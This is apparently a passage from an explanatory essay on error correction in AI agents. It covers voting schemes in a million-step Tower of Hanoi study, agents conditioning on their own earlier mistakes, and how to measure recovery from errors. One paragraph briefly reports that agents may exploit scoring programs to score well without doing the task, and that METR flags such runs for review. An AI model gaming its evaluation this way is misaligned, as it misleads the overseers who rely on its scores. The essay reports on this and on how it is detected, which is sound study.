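With *p* at 50% and a test that accepts all the correct work and 10% of the incorrect work, 91% of the accepted work is correct. If the agent judges its own work instead, it might approve many of its mistakes, because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake might also hide it. If it approves all its correct work and 80% of its mistakes, only 56% of what it approves is correct, compared with 50% without any checking. Outside feedback is much more useful than a second look because a crash or failed test gives the model new information, while rereading relies on the same knowledge that produced the answer. The difference can be smaller when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with a finished sudoku.

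The number of attempts also needs a limit. If the agent can never do a task, the test that passes 10% of wrong work will pass at least one of five wrong attempts 41% of the time, and with unlimited attempts it will eventually pass one. Retrying can therefore make failed work look finished even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. METR also has to guard against agents that exploit the scoring program to get a good score without doing the task. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

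Agents have improved at using feedback. When Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent with runs by a newer model, the newer one was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating a failed action. But agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out the relevant information. Rubey and colleagues' agents recovered from a malformed command when they could see that the intended change had not happened.

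### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking success at correcting errors used no outside test. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that starts with disks of different sizes stacked on one of three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 1,048,575 for 20.

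Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle into individual moves and gave each one to a separate agent. They discarded any response that showed general signs of risk. They counted each remaining response as a vote for a move and kept collecting votes until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. The models completed the puzzle with no errors in more than a million steps.

A little probability theory shows how this can work. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes are for the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins. It contains exactly *k* more wrong votes than right ones. Turning every vote into its opposite gives a sequence in which the right answer wins, and this one is more probable by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*. Every losing sequence has a winning partner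 of this kind, so the odds against the wrong answer are the same overall:

chance that the wrong answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

For *p* = 99%, that is about (0.01/0.99)^*k*, and each extra vote of required lead makes a wrong result 99 times rarer. Over the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Wrong moves expected | Chance of a perfect run |
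|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

With voters this accurate, reaching a lead of four takes just over four votes per step on average, or about 4.3 million votes for the whole task. A task 99 times as long would need a lead of only five. Redundancy therefore grows with the logarithm of the task's length, as it did in von Neumann's multiplexed machines.

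Less accurate voters need many more votes. If each vote is right only 60% of the time, a 99% chance of a perfect run requires a lead of 46 votes, which takes about 230 votes per move. If each vote is right less than 50% of the time and there is only one rival answer, the wrong answer is more likely to win.

The formula also holds only if *p* is high on every move, which a high average doesn't guarantee. If a model preferred the wrong answer on one move in 10,000, its average accuracy might fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But the puzzle would contain about 105 such moves, and voting would select the wrong answer on nearly all of them. Shared errors like these also limit voting among different models. The perfect run suggests that this puzzle contained no such moves for these voters.

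The Tower of Hanoi is well suited to the method. A short rule solves the puzzle. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk goes one peg further in a fixed direction, and on every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The last move and the current position are therefore enough to work out the next move. Answers are also short and exact, so a program can count identical votes and check whether a move is legal. Votes are harder to count for legal advice, because two good paragraphs will seldom match word for word and somebody would have to decide whether they agree.

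### Mistakes that stay in view

Splitting the puzzle into separate moves had another advantage, because models can become more likely to make a mistake when the text in front of them contains their own earlier mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found this effect, which they call self-conditioning, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models both the plan and the knowledge that a long task required, so that the models only had to carry it out. The length of the text did not fully explain the effect. A plausible reason is that a language model continues whatever text it has, and text full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

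Larger models were no less prone to losing accuracy after a mistake. "Thinking" models, which write out reasoning before they answer, were less prone to it and could carry out much longer tasks in one go. When every step must be right, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent complete about ten times as many steps, but an agent whose accuracy drops after its first mistake loses much of that gain.

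An agent that sees only the current position can't imitate mistakes in the record of its earlier moves. *LEAD* (2026) studies this kind of isolation on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places. At each step, the model receives the current state and returns one move and the next state. But if it returns a wrong state, it has no history at the next step that would reveal the error, so it will calculate a move that is correct for the wrong position. The paper's title calls this problem the "No-Recovery Bottleneck".

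This trade-off is harder to resolve for what METR considers a long task. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because they could be divided among many people. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent doing this work needs its history, including its mistakes. Splitting the work into isolated steps would protect the agent from its earlier errors, but would also remove the information it needs to find the next problem. A summary that keeps the lessons and omits the failed attempts might avoid some of the damage, provided that whoever writes it knows which attempts failed.

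### From puzzles to open-ended work

Correction works best where someone can divide the task in advance and easily test each piece against a standard unaffected by the agent's misunderstandings. Formal mathematical proofs meet these conditions well. Converting a large program from one programming language to another meets them nearly as well if the old version comes with thorough tests. Correction is harder when choosing a research question, because there is no agreed list of steps and evidence that the choice was wrong may take a year to appear.

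The newest results broadly fit this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November evaluations. According to a second-hand account, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly but were weaker at tasks that needed judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

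Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Such code is testable in principle, but Jiang and colleagues found many silent bugs in this kind of software that existing tests had missed, so agents working on it may get less useful feedback than one would expect. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates and aren't conclusive.

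An agent that never makes a mistake and one that fixes all its mistakes get the same average success rate, so that rate can't show whether an agent repairs its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues test this more directly by running the same tasks with and without deliberately injected faults. They divide the accuracy with faults by the accuracy without them, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They also calculate how often an agent states more confidence in a task it completes than in one it fails. An agent that scores near 0.5, the level of chance, can't tell its user which work to check. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that evaluators should record everything an agent does and test whether a system that acts on the world can recover. It also warns that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic, a difference that a count of failures would not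 show.

Zhao proposes an experiment that would distinguish between the explanations for METR's curves. Researchers would take one task, stop it at several lengths, run each version many times and plant errors at known points. If the planted errors make later steps worse, the agent is conditioning on its own mistakes. If the agent finds and removes the errors, it is recovering. If neither happens and some tasks fail every time, those tasks are too hard for the agent.

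Researchers could use the same method on work that has no automatic score. They could plant a false assumption early in a draft research plan, such as a wrong belief about what an instrument can detect, and let an agent develop the plan for several days. Experts who did not know which plans had been given the error would then judge whether the final version still depended on it. If agents removed such errors without any hint that something was wrong, and about as often as they now fix a failing program, that would be good evidence that they can correct their own mistakes in open-ended work.
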